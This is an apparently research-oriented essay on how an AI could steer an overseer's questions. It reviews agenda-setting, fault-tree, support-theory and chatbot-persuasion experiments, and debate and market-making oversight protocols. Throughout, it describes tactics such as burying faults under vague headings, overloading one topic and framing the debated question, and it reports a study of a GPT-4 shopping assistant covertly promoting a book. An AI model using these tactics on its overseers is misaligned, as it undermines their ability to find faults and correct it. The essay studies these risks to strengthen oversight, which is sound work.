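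List's model fits best where people have to honour past decisions, for example because a court must follow precedent or a government would lose credibility by reversing itself. An engineer who realises that her views conflict can go back on an earlier answer, such as her judgement that the test is good enough. That may be harder if she has already written "passes acceptance test, therefore safe" in a report to her manager.

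### Issues that never come up

The agenda setters discussed so far all wanted a group or a person to decide something. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up for decision. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack an old university policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear seeming disloyal, expect no support, or think the university would never act on his proposal anyway. The minutes would show no conflict about the policy.

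Bachrach and Baratz wanted researchers to look for such silences as well as study the decisions that groups make. This is difficult because countless issues go unraised at any meeting, most of them because nobody cares about them. The engineer's sixteen unasked questions present the same difficulty, since only one of them mattered.

The professor's silence also differs from the overseer's, because he knows exactly what he isn't saying. An AI could put her in his position, though, by giving her so much detail on one topic that she gave up on the other questions she had in mind. The next section describes experiments on television news that test whether an issue seems less important to individual viewers when they hear less about it.

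The political scientist William Riker coined the word *heresthetic* for the art of winning by restructuring a choice. A politician who uses it arranges the situation so that people's existing preferences produce the result he wants, whereas a speaker using rhetoric tries to change those preferences. Riker's examples of heresthetic included controlling the agenda and voting strategically. A politician can also introduce a new consideration that splits the majority opposing him.

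Ali and colleagues show that a chair whose group is deciding one or two issues can gain by adding another, even one on which he already has exactly what he wants. The extra issue creates combinations that appeal to both him and a majority, so he can eventually get his way on everything.

The engineer decides alone, so a new consideration can't influence her decision by splitting a majority. Suppose she prefers a more reliable version of the software to a cheaper one until the AI mentions that the cheaper one also saves electricity. If she hadn't thought of electricity, the AI has given her useful information, and she may be right to change her mind. If she had already taken electricity into account and now gives it more weight just because she has been reading about it, restructuring the choice has changed her preference, as it can change the outcome of a vote.

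### How an AI differs from a committee chair

An AI that only answers questions has less power than any of these chairs. It can't block a topic from the agenda or end the discussion. The passage about the reservoir made the engineer less likely to ask about the alarms, but she still could have asked. A chair who controlled the list of questions could have prevented her from asking.

In other ways the AI is better placed. Committee members can usually draw on colleagues, staff and their own experience, while the engineer gets most of her information about the software from the AI. The AI also wrote the software and chose which version to show her before she had asked any questions, which put it in much the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent. I think this is the closest match between an AI and a political agenda setter, because it doesn't depend on a divided board or on any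 mistake by the overseer.

A utility worried that one engineer will miss something might replace her with the three-member board. Three people would probably think of more questions than one, so the board may well be more likely to ask about the alarms. But it could reach either decision, depending on whether it votes on the requirements or on the software as a whole. An AI that affects how the board organises its discussion could influence which voting method it uses, so the board should choose the method before it starts talking to the AI.

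More time would help the engineer more than the board. With enough time, either could ask about all twenty topics, but the board's members might still disagree about what counts as sound alarm logic or adequate manual operation. If they did, their decision would still depend on which question the chair put to the vote.

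## How people come to overlook hypotheses and treat questions as settled

More time would let the engineer ask about all twenty topics, but only if she could think of them. She has to put the list of topics together from memory and from what the AI tells her, and people are surprisingly bad at noticing what such a list leaves out.

### A list with branches missing

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people read one for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one without three of the named branches. The students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts each branch accounted for.

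Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 failures in 100 to "all other problems" and another 39 to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined. For students whose tree left out those three branches, the share for "all other problems" should therefore have risen to 46.8. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), the researchers' later account, reports that it only doubled, to about 15. These students gave the other 31 or so to the causes still listed, although their instructions said that the branches shown probably didn't cover every possibility.

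A second study by the same researchers produced the same result, and people shown a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail for any reason. An overseer who reads a short list of risks may therefore misjudge which risk is largest and think the whole system is safer than she otherwise would.

*Fault Trees* also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was presented as two separate branches. The AI at the water utility could truthfully list the risks of its software as a dry summer, a change in the electricity tariff, wear on the pumps and "other operational matters". The first three headings all concern the night schedule, while the alarms fall under the fourth.

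Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, found that the main reason for the students' mistake was that causes missing from the page didn't come to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to made the mistake worse. They also tested whether it came from trusting whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes, which would have been sensible. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and traced none of the mistake to credibility. If the same is true of a list written by an AI, the engineer can't protect herself just by distrusting the AI, because she could doubt every item on its list and still not think of the missing one.

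### Named and unnamed possibilities

Support theory is an attempt to explain such results with a general account of how people judge probabilities. Its central idea, which Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, set out, is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of description A as opposed to description B is

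support(A) / (support(A) + support(B))

A description usually gains support when someone unpacks it, which means replacing a general phrase with a list of specific cases. Suppose the engineer weighs "the software is sound", with a support of 8, against "the software has some serious fault", with a support of 2. She is 8 / 10 = 80% sure that it is sound, which is just enough for her to sign. A colleague then rephrases the second description as "a fault in the alarms, the dosing, the backup power or something else". The new description covers the same faults, but its support might rise to 4. Her confidence would then fall to 8 / 12 = 67%, although she has learned nothing new about the software.

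An AI that wants its overseer to sign off on software would name the reasons the software should work and group the possible faults under one vague phrase.

Doctors show the effect as well. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with pain in her lower abdomen. Half of them judged the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half saw a list that also named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

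Another experiment in the same paper is closer to question steering, because the participants had to decide whether to investigate further. The researchers described a woman with a fever, a headache and lupus to 148 medical students and told them all that many diagnoses were possible. Half the students read only one example, sinusitis, and 20% of them recommended a CAT scan of the head. The other half also read the names of four more serious conditions, and 32% of them recommended the scan. A scan is a way of asking a question about the patient, and more students wanted one after reading extra examples that gave no information about her. The experiment can't show whether these examples reminded the students of diagnoses they had overlooked or whether the students took them as a hint from the person who wrote the case. It is still relevant to the engineer, because she might well take an AI's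 examples as hints too.

Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking a general event into examples can lower rather than raise its judged probability when the examples are untypical. People thought death from disease less likely when the named diseases were uncommon causes of death. An AI could therefore give its overseer a long list of possible faults and still leave them less worried than before, if it chose untypical faults such as a typing error in the manual or a lightning strike on the control room.

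### Questions about the fault one already suspects

When people do have a hypothesis, it influences what they ask. In one experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, which they could discover by proposing other sets of three. Many suspected that the rule was even numbers rising by two. They proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12, heard that these fitted, and announced their rule, but the actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

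Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this the positive test strategy. People examine cases where they would expect something to happen if their hypothesis were true. Klayman and Ha point out that a positive test can also refute a hypothesis, although the strategy is often described as looking for confirmation. If 8, 10, 12 had broken the rule, that would have refuted the suspicion about even numbers. They also argue that the strategy is usually a good one when people are looking for something rare, such as a fault. An engineer who suspects the backup power, for example, should ask about power cuts rather than normal operation.

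Asking only about cases where one expects a problem fails when the true explanation is broader than the suspected one. Suppose an engineer hears that alarm software lost some alarms during a trial in which a sensor was broken. She suspects the broken sensor and asks what happens when other sensors break, and the AI truthfully tells her that the software loses alarms then too. Every answer fits her hypothesis, so she orders better sensors. The actual cause is that the software can lose an alarm that arrives while an operator is acknowledging another. This happens when a broken sensor sends alarms in bursts, but it also happens during a storm when every sensor works. She could have discovered this only by asking about a case where she expected no alarms to be lost.

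The AI needn't mislead her about any of this. It could steer her simply by mentioning the broken sensor first.

### When a question feels finished

The philosopher Jane Friedman holds that having a question open, or inquiring into it, means having an attitude towards it such as wondering or curiosity, and that believing an answer closes the question. In *Inquiry and Belief* (2019), she defends a norm that one shouldn't inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. By this norm, someone who is convinced that the train leaves at six shouldn't wonder when it leaves.

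Other philosophers, among them Elise Woodard, object that people sensibly double-check things they already believe. A parent who believes the oven is off may still go back to look. Much of an overseer's job is double-checking of this kind. If belief had to close a question, the engineer could investigate the alarms only by first giving up her belief that they work. The earlier definition of a settled question also covers some questions that Friedman would leave open. The engineer may stop asking about the alarms because it is ten to five, not because she believes anything about them.

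If people believe things too firmly, belief is a poor reason to stop investigating a question. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds of a million to 1 or more, they were right 90% of the time, which would have justified odds of 9 to 1.

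In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that nobody has time to think everything through, so everyone needs some rule for when to stop, and people often stop when an explanation makes things feel clear. But it is possible to produce that feeling without the understanding. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which explain everything at once, and bureaucratic scores, which reduce a messy situation to one number. The mistake is hard to correct because someone who has stopped thinking about a subject won't discover that she stopped too early.

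Experiments support the middle of this argument quite well. In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues asked people to give their first answer to a reasoning problem, say how right it felt, and then reconsider for as long as they liked. The more right the first answer felt, the less time people spent reconsidering it and the less often they changed it. That is only a correlation, but Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn (2008) came closer to showing a cause. They had people learn word pairs on two different schedules. People recalled both sets equally well but felt they knew one set less well. They chose to study that set again, which suggests they relied on this feeling to decide whether to continue, even when it was wrong.

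But these participants were solving puzzles and memorising words, and a clear explanation can also make people more curious. In a 2009 study by Min Jeong Kang and colleagues, people were most curious about trivia questions when they were moderately confident of the answer, and less curious when they had no idea. The engineer's afternoon fits both findings. After the AI explained the cost clearly, she stopped asking about it and asked three questions about energy. Nguyen's argument explains why she didn't return to cost, but not why she stayed away from the alarms. It could explain that only if an answer made the whole software seem clear to her, such as a readiness score of 96 out of 100.

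Deadlines have a similar effect. Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found in 1983 that people under time pressure relied more on whatever they had heard first. Time pressure had less effect when they expected to have to justify their judgment, as the engineer presumably does.

Scientists who rely on AI tools may also believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) call this the illusion of exploratory breadth in *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research*. For example, a psychologist who replaces human participants with a language model can study what people write in surveys but not how they behave when their hands are cold. Messeri and Crockett warn of the illusion but didn't measure how common it is. An overseer could have a similar illusion if the AI answers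 some questions in detail and others briefly. She may feel that she has covered the software once she has worked through all the topics on which the AI gave interesting answers.

### Television news and search suggestions

*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, by Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder (1982), reports two of the best-known experiments on how information directs attention. Residents of New Haven watched the evening news for several days without knowing that the researchers had edited it. In the first experiment, some participants saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence. All participants rated the importance of various national problems before and after the week. Defence rose from sixth place to second among those who saw the extra stories, with no comparable rise among the other participants.

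In the second experiment, stories about pollution had a similar effect, but stories about inflation had none, probably because viewers already considered inflation extremely important. An engineer who is already worried about alarms may likewise be hard to distract from them. The experiments added stories, so they don't show that an issue fades just because nobody mentions it, but an issue can drop in a ranking because another has risen.

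The groups were small, and viewers who raised their ratings may have learned something, since a story about weak defences is also evidence that defences are weak. Later work at least supports the basic effect. Gary King and colleagues (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen topics in random weeks, and social media users posted more about those topics when the stories appeared. Posts are more relevant here than ratings because people decided for themselves what to bring up.

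Search engines influence what people search for by suggesting ways to complete their queries. In *The Search Suggestion Effect*, Robert Epstein and colleagues (2024) found that negative suggestions attract far more clicks than others. A search engine could therefore help a candidate by hiding negative suggestions about that candidate alone. They estimate that this could turn an even split among undecided voters into roughly 90 to 10. This estimate warrants caution because participants used a simulated search engine to learn about unfamiliar candidates and stated a preference straight away, with no friends, newspapers or rival campaigns to correct the impression. The finding about clicks doesn't depend on the extrapolation to elections and is more relevant to an overseer.

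### Questions put to chatbots

*Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024) measured how the ending of an AI's answer affects the number of questions people ask. In this experiment in Japan, 300 people used a chatbot to form opinions on proposals such as doggy bags in restaurants, and 282 of them were included in the analysis. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Everyone started with the same pre-typed request for an overview.

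Each participant used one of four versions. The first just answered questions. The second added one-line summaries of what a supporter and an opponent of the proposal might think. The third ended with a hint that a certain kind of person would be in favour and another kind against, each "for one reason or another", without giving the reasons. The fourth gave the same kind of hint, with links that people could click to hear the reasons.

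| End of the first answer | Questions per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 3.56 | 567 seconds |
| Summaries of two opinions | 3.54 | 532 seconds |
| Hint at two opinions | 4.27 | 680 seconds |
| Hint with links | 4.96 | 574 seconds |

One vague sentence at the end of one answer therefore increased the number of questions by a fifth. The hint also made people write about more aspects of the proposal, covering 47.0% of a list the researchers had compiled, compared with 42.1% for the plain version. But people who read the two summaries covered 47.1% while asking fewer questions and taking less time, though their lead over the plain group was not statistically significant. More questions don't necessarily mean broader knowledge, because some only recover what the AI could have put in its first answer.

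The links raised the total number of questions but apparently replaced about half of those people would have come up with themselves. People with links typed only about two questions per task and clicked for the rest, while people who had the hint without links had to write all their own. An overseer who clicks through an AI's suggestions may finish with a long transcript that contains very few of her own questions.

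The evidence is a little weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. Each person did three tasks, but the analysis seems to treat all 846 tasks as coming from different people. This probably doesn't matter much for the difference between the hint and the links, which is large, but it could matter for the result about aspects covered, which was only just significant.

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) gave 528 people in the UK ten minutes to ask a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. They told the assistant to promote one of the books subtly, play down that book's weaknesses and tell no lies. *Norwegian Wood* was chosen by 70% of people when the assistant promoted it and by 34% when the assistant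 promoted *Kafka on the Shore*.

Afterwards 39% of participants didn't think the assistant had been trying to influence them, even though they had been told in the instructions that it served a seller who preferred to sell certain books. Even among those who had noticed, the difference between the two versions of the assistant was 30 percentage points, compared with 45 among those who hadn't. The gap between these two figures could be chance (p = 0.09). A smaller trial with the open model Llama 3.1 and 138 people gave similar results.

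The researchers counted purchases, not questions, but one conversation they print shows how the two are connected. The customer mentioned liking fantasy and crime novels. The assistant admitted that this pointed to *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish fall from the sky. It then praised the pleasure of trying something different, and the customer asked to hear more about *Norwegian Wood*. The customer asked about *Kafka on the Shore* only after a long description of *Norwegian Wood*.

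People are also easy to steer when they choose a novel. The purchase was hypothetical, and readers have no strong reason to resist a book by the same author at about the same price. An engineer would lose more by giving in, and her conclusion, unlike a preference for one Murakami novel over another, can be incorrect.

Few studies measure both what people ask after an AI answers and how often they ask. Nikhil Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, classified the queries people typed while researching a controversial topic. Among people using conversational AI search, a larger share of queries favoured the opinion they already held than among people using ordinary web search. An AI that agreed with them increased this bias. The 2026 studies already described found that people ask less after an assistant has questioned them, and start with narrower queries on ChatGPT than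 on Google. None of these experiments included a serious fault that people could discover only by asking a particular question, then measured how often they found it after different truthful answers. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to design, and it would test question steering far more directly than any experiment on shopping.

### Would a professional do better?

Most participants in this research were students, television viewers or people recruited online. A trained overseer knows more about the subject and has more at stake than they did, and may have learned to look for what is missing.

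Knowing the subject helps less than one would expect. The fault-tree researchers repeated their experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience, and the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The Stanford doctors, too, should have thought of appendicitis without help. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man admitted with a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. The four average answers should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

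Engineers have also treated open questions as settled. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did. A US congressional committee blamed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam on engineers who were absolutely certain they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction.

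Training does seem to help somewhat. Trafton Drew and colleagues hid a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a typical lung nodule, in a set of chest scans and asked people to search the scans for nodules. In their 2013 report, 20 of 24 radiologists missed the gorilla, compared with all of the untrained people. The radiologists were also far better at finding nodules.

The mechanics, doctors and radiologists in these experiments mostly worked alone from a single page or picture and couldn't ask questions. A conversation gives an overseer chances to notice an overlooked cause that a printed tree doesn't, since any answer might happen to mention one, such as an alarm. It also gives the AI a new chance to redirect her each time she asks a question. Nobody has yet measured which of these matters more for people who oversee AI systems for a living.

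## Who chooses the next question in consultancy, debate and other oversight procedures

The engineer and her AI talked without any rules about who could raise which questions. Researchers have designed more structured ways for a person to judge the claims of an AI that knows more than she does. In each, somebody sets the main question at the start, such as whether to approve the software, and somebody chooses the smaller questions along the way. An honest AI may be able to influence either choice.

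### One AI and a judge

In consultancy, a judge questions a single AI that argues for one answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this mostly with people in the AI's role, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judge saw a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story. The consultant had read the story and had to defend one of the answers, which was wrong half the time. The two took turns writing. The consultant could show the judge short passages, which the software verified as quotations from the story. The judge could ask for anything and decided when to stop.

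The judge therefore chooses every question after the first. The consultant can influence her choice through what he quotes, and if he leaves out the decisive passage, nobody but the judge will ask about it. Judges got 74% of the answers right. Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Unlike the AI at the water utility, these consultants were free to lie, but they couldn't fake a quotation.

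The engineer's afternoon is closer to open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. An AI that has written some software will normally defend it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge a stronger one on nine sets of questions. A consultant convinced these judges just as often when it had picked the wrong answer as when it had picked the right one, so the judges' questions evidently did little to expose a sincere mistake.

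People can fail to expose a mistake even when they have plenty of time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Half also got a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4, but they did no better than the rest (73% against 74%).

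Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the exam questions from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people who could question an AI beat both the AI and people working alone. Participants who got the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Harder questions probably took more messages, so this doesn't mean that asking did any harm. But some of the success may have come from people answering what they already knew and otherwise deferring to the AI. If so, the exam results are weaker evidence for the value of questioning than they first appear. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the timed stories, where participants could hardly have known the answers already.

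### Two AIs and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the AI an opponent. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge picks as the winner the AI that gave the most true and useful information. The judge doesn't ask any questions during the debate. The debaters choose the smaller questions, because each statement determines what the other side has to respond to.

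"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge who wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but Alice had a reason to mention them because they were an argument against Bob's proposal.

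Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers, in which the opponent chooses which part of a claim to question, so the judge doesn't need to know where the error is. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000. The true number is 168, but the judge can't count them all. Alice must also state how many there are up to 500. If she gives the true number, 95, her total implies that there are 74 between 501 and 1,000, where there are only 73. Bob picks that half, and Alice has to divide it again. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check for herself.

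"AI safety via debate" compares debate with amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for an AI to answer. A model then learns to imitate the person's questions, so it may never learn to ask one that wouldn't have occurred to a person. A debater can learn to find such questions because it wins by finding them.

A second AI arguing against approval would be very useful to the engineer, who has never considered that software might discard an alarm and so wouldn't know to ask about it. Even if the first AI talked about the reservoir for as long as the rules allowed, the second could then tell her in one sentence that the software discards a low-pressure alarm if it arrives while an operator is acknowledging another.

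Experiments support at least part of this argument. When Michael and colleagues gave the consultant an opponent, judges got 84% right instead of 74% (p = 0.04), and they needed an average of 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, they found no such advantage (78% in debate and 80% in consultancy). Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear advantage with AI debaters, again using science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read:

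| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

They also made the AIs more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With an AI model as judge, this made verdicts more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. If this pattern continues as AIs improve, an overseer who questions a single AI will increasingly need an opponent to argue against that AI.

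Much of the benefit of debate may come from debaters quoting a text the judge can't see. When Kenton and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters saw, debate was at best slightly better than having the judge answer alone. The engineer could read the code but doesn't have time, so her position is probably more like that of a judge who can't see the text.

### A judge who asks questions

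The judge can also take part in a debate. In the interactive version that Khan and colleagues tested, she could post a comment or a question to a debater after each round, for everyone to see. This allowed her to raise a neglected topic, but according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by AI, it had little effect on how often human judges were right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also found no significant effect in preliminary tests with an AI judge for a 2026 study described below.

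Michael and colleagues, by contrast, thought judges' questions were one reason their debates had succeeded where earlier experiments had failed, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). But their debates were also longer, and their judges couldn't read the story at all, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the questions.

If the opponent already brings up whatever matters, the judge's questions add little, and an AI that steers them does little damage. But the judges may have asked poor questions, or had too few chances to ask good ones. The debates in the study by Khan and colleagues lasted three rounds, so at most two of the judge's contributions could change what a debater wrote.

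Judges can also stop too early, which an opponent can't prevent. In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had changed her mind and stopped immediately. Requiring judges to wait one more round might prevent some of these mistakes and would be easy to implement, though these shares come from only about 25 mistakes.

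Another version lets the debaters question each other. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes cross-examination, in which one debater questions a copy of its opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate, and the judge sees the answers. Since the copy hasn't seen the later arguments, it can't adjust its answers to fit them.

### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a procedure without two opposing sides. One model predicts what a person will think about a given question at the end of the procedure. A second model then shows her text chosen to move her opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The first model updates its prediction, and the two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.

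Suppose the first model predicts that the engineer will end up 80% sure that the software is safe. The second model could praise the contractor, which might raise her confidence to 90%, or tell her about the discarded alarms, which might lower it to 5%. It tells her about the alarms because that would move her by 75 points instead of 10. Once the first model has learned to predict this, it gives 5% from the start. The engineer doesn't ask anything, and the second model chooses everything she hears. The second model would also be rewarded for a misleading remark if it moved her further and no later remark corrected it.

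*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts the idea to groups of language models that trade on claims. Each model is rewarded only for its current trade, which is intended to give it less reason to plan ahead. This matters for question steering because a model that steers has to plan ahead, choosing its words for their effect on a later question.

The table sets out who could bring up the alarms under each procedure:

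| Procedure | Who chooses the next question | Who could raise the alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The judge, influenced by the AI's answers | The judge, or the AI if it is willing |
| Debate | The two debaters | Either debater, if it would gain |
| Debate with a questioning judge | The debaters and the judge | Either debater or the judge |
| Market making | The second model | The second model, if the alarms would change the person's mind |

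An overseer could also draw her questions at random, write them in advance or ask the AI for them, which later sections discuss.

### When an opponent will mention the alarms

A second AI will tell the engineer about the discarded alarms only if it knows about them, gains from mentioning them, and is debating a question to which they are relevant.

The two debaters are often copies of the same model, which Irving and colleagues recommend as an easy way to match them in strength. But copies tend to overlook the same things. If nobody has replayed last winter's storm, both debaters may believe that the alarms work. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. This would help a debater notice that its opponent was hiding something, but not find something they had both overlooked. Debaters also miss evidence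 they have access to. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the honest debater had the whole story available but failed to use important evidence from it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested how much the critic in a debate needs to know. One AI solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution, the critic agreed or objected, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't do well by approving everything. In three of the five combinations of models tested, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and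 adding it didn't help. The judges in those two combinations also checked less for themselves with a critic present, and treated its opinion as testimony.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. They also found that the critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. If this holds for work like the engineer's, she needs one objection from a well-informed second AI more than she needs a long debate.

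Debate usually gives an opponent a motive to point out what the other side leaves out, since whatever hurts one side helps the other. But suppose the utility has already decided to replace its old software, and two AIs debate which of two new versions to buy. Both versions discard alarms. Neither AI can win by mentioning this, because it counts equally against both, so the engineer may hear a debate that is otherwise excellent but never mentions the discarded alarms.

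An opponent also has to choose which points to make. In the debates that Irving and colleagues have in mind, the best play follows a single line of argument, and a debater who switches to another admits defeat. If the software had two serious faults, the engineer might therefore hear about only one. That would be enough for her to refuse the software, but if she had that fault corrected and then signed, the utility would still get software with the other fault.

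The engineer can also lose the benefit of an opponent through the question she chooses. Suppose she has the AIs debate "does it save energy?", because energy was the most interesting topic in her first conversation. The second AI argues that it doesn't. With invented numbers, its best points might affect her like this:

| Point the second AI could make | Fall in her confidence that the software saves energy | Fall in her confidence that she should approve it |
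|---|---|---|
| Pumping water uphill takes as much power at night as by day | 30 points | 3 points |
| In a dry summer the pumps must run by day as well | 10 points | 5 points |
| The software discards some alarms | 0 points | 60 points |

The second AI starts with the pumping, since that is its best chance of winning. The first replies that the software also runs each pump at its most efficient speed, and that the meters showed lower consumption during a trial. The engineer correctly concludes that the software saves energy, but nobody has mentioned the alarms. If the second AI had brought them up, it would have wasted a turn, and a fair judge would have had to disregard the remark. Market making would also leave out the alarms on this question, because news about them wouldn't change anyone's opinion about energy.

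If the question were "should the utility approve this software?", the same opponent, with the same knowledge and desire to win, would start with the alarms. An AI that wants approval could therefore steer the engineer before the debate begins, by influencing which question the engineer asks. Michael and colleagues warn of a similar risk, that debaters might persuade a judge to commit to a framing of the question that leads to an answer against her interests.

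But a broad question about approval requires the engineer to weigh savings, risks and the state of the old software against each other. Irving and colleagues worry that debate may handle such judgements badly because it explores only one line of evidence. That is enough when there is a fault as serious as this one, but it may not be when there are a dozen small ones.

### Correct verdicts and other questions

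Two later studies tested debate on people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as how well cloth masks work. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o, and could ask questions in both. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

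The advantage of debate came mostly from the people with mainstream views. They went from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates. For the sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between the two procedures was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than GPT-4o, wrote the arguments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), and consultancy again made no clear difference. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance. A utility that replaced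 its engineer with a cheaper AI judge to save her time couldn't rely on getting the same benefit.

These experiments all measured whether verdicts were correct, not whether anyone had steered the judge's questions. The researchers chose the main question and showed it to the judge, so she didn't face the task the engineer failed at. Judged only by its verdict, the debate about energy would count as a complete success. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, make the general point that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the judge comes to believe.

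Carro and colleagues came closest to testing what people learn about a question that nobody has debated. Some participants read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. They then said whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy in this part of the study rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues describe as a benefit that transfers to related topics, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). They had also instructed the debaters to argue in line with a general position on the topic, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever existed. This should have made it easier for readers to work out the second answer from the first, whereas a debate about energy would not help an engineer work out the answer to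 a question about the alarms.

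## Whether the overseer can ask the AI what to ask

The engineer could use one of her four questions to ask the AI what she should ask. If it answers honestly and well, she will hear about the alarms even though she had never thought of the fault.

### Wentworth and Shlegeris

John Wentworth's post *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022) argued that people who inspect an AI's reasoning for bad intentions will miss any harm the AI never thinks about. Commenting on the post, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agreed that a powerful enough AI could do terrible damage this way, just as people can build a house on an ant colony without considering whether the ants will resist. But he thought an AI that deliberately deceives people was a much greater danger.

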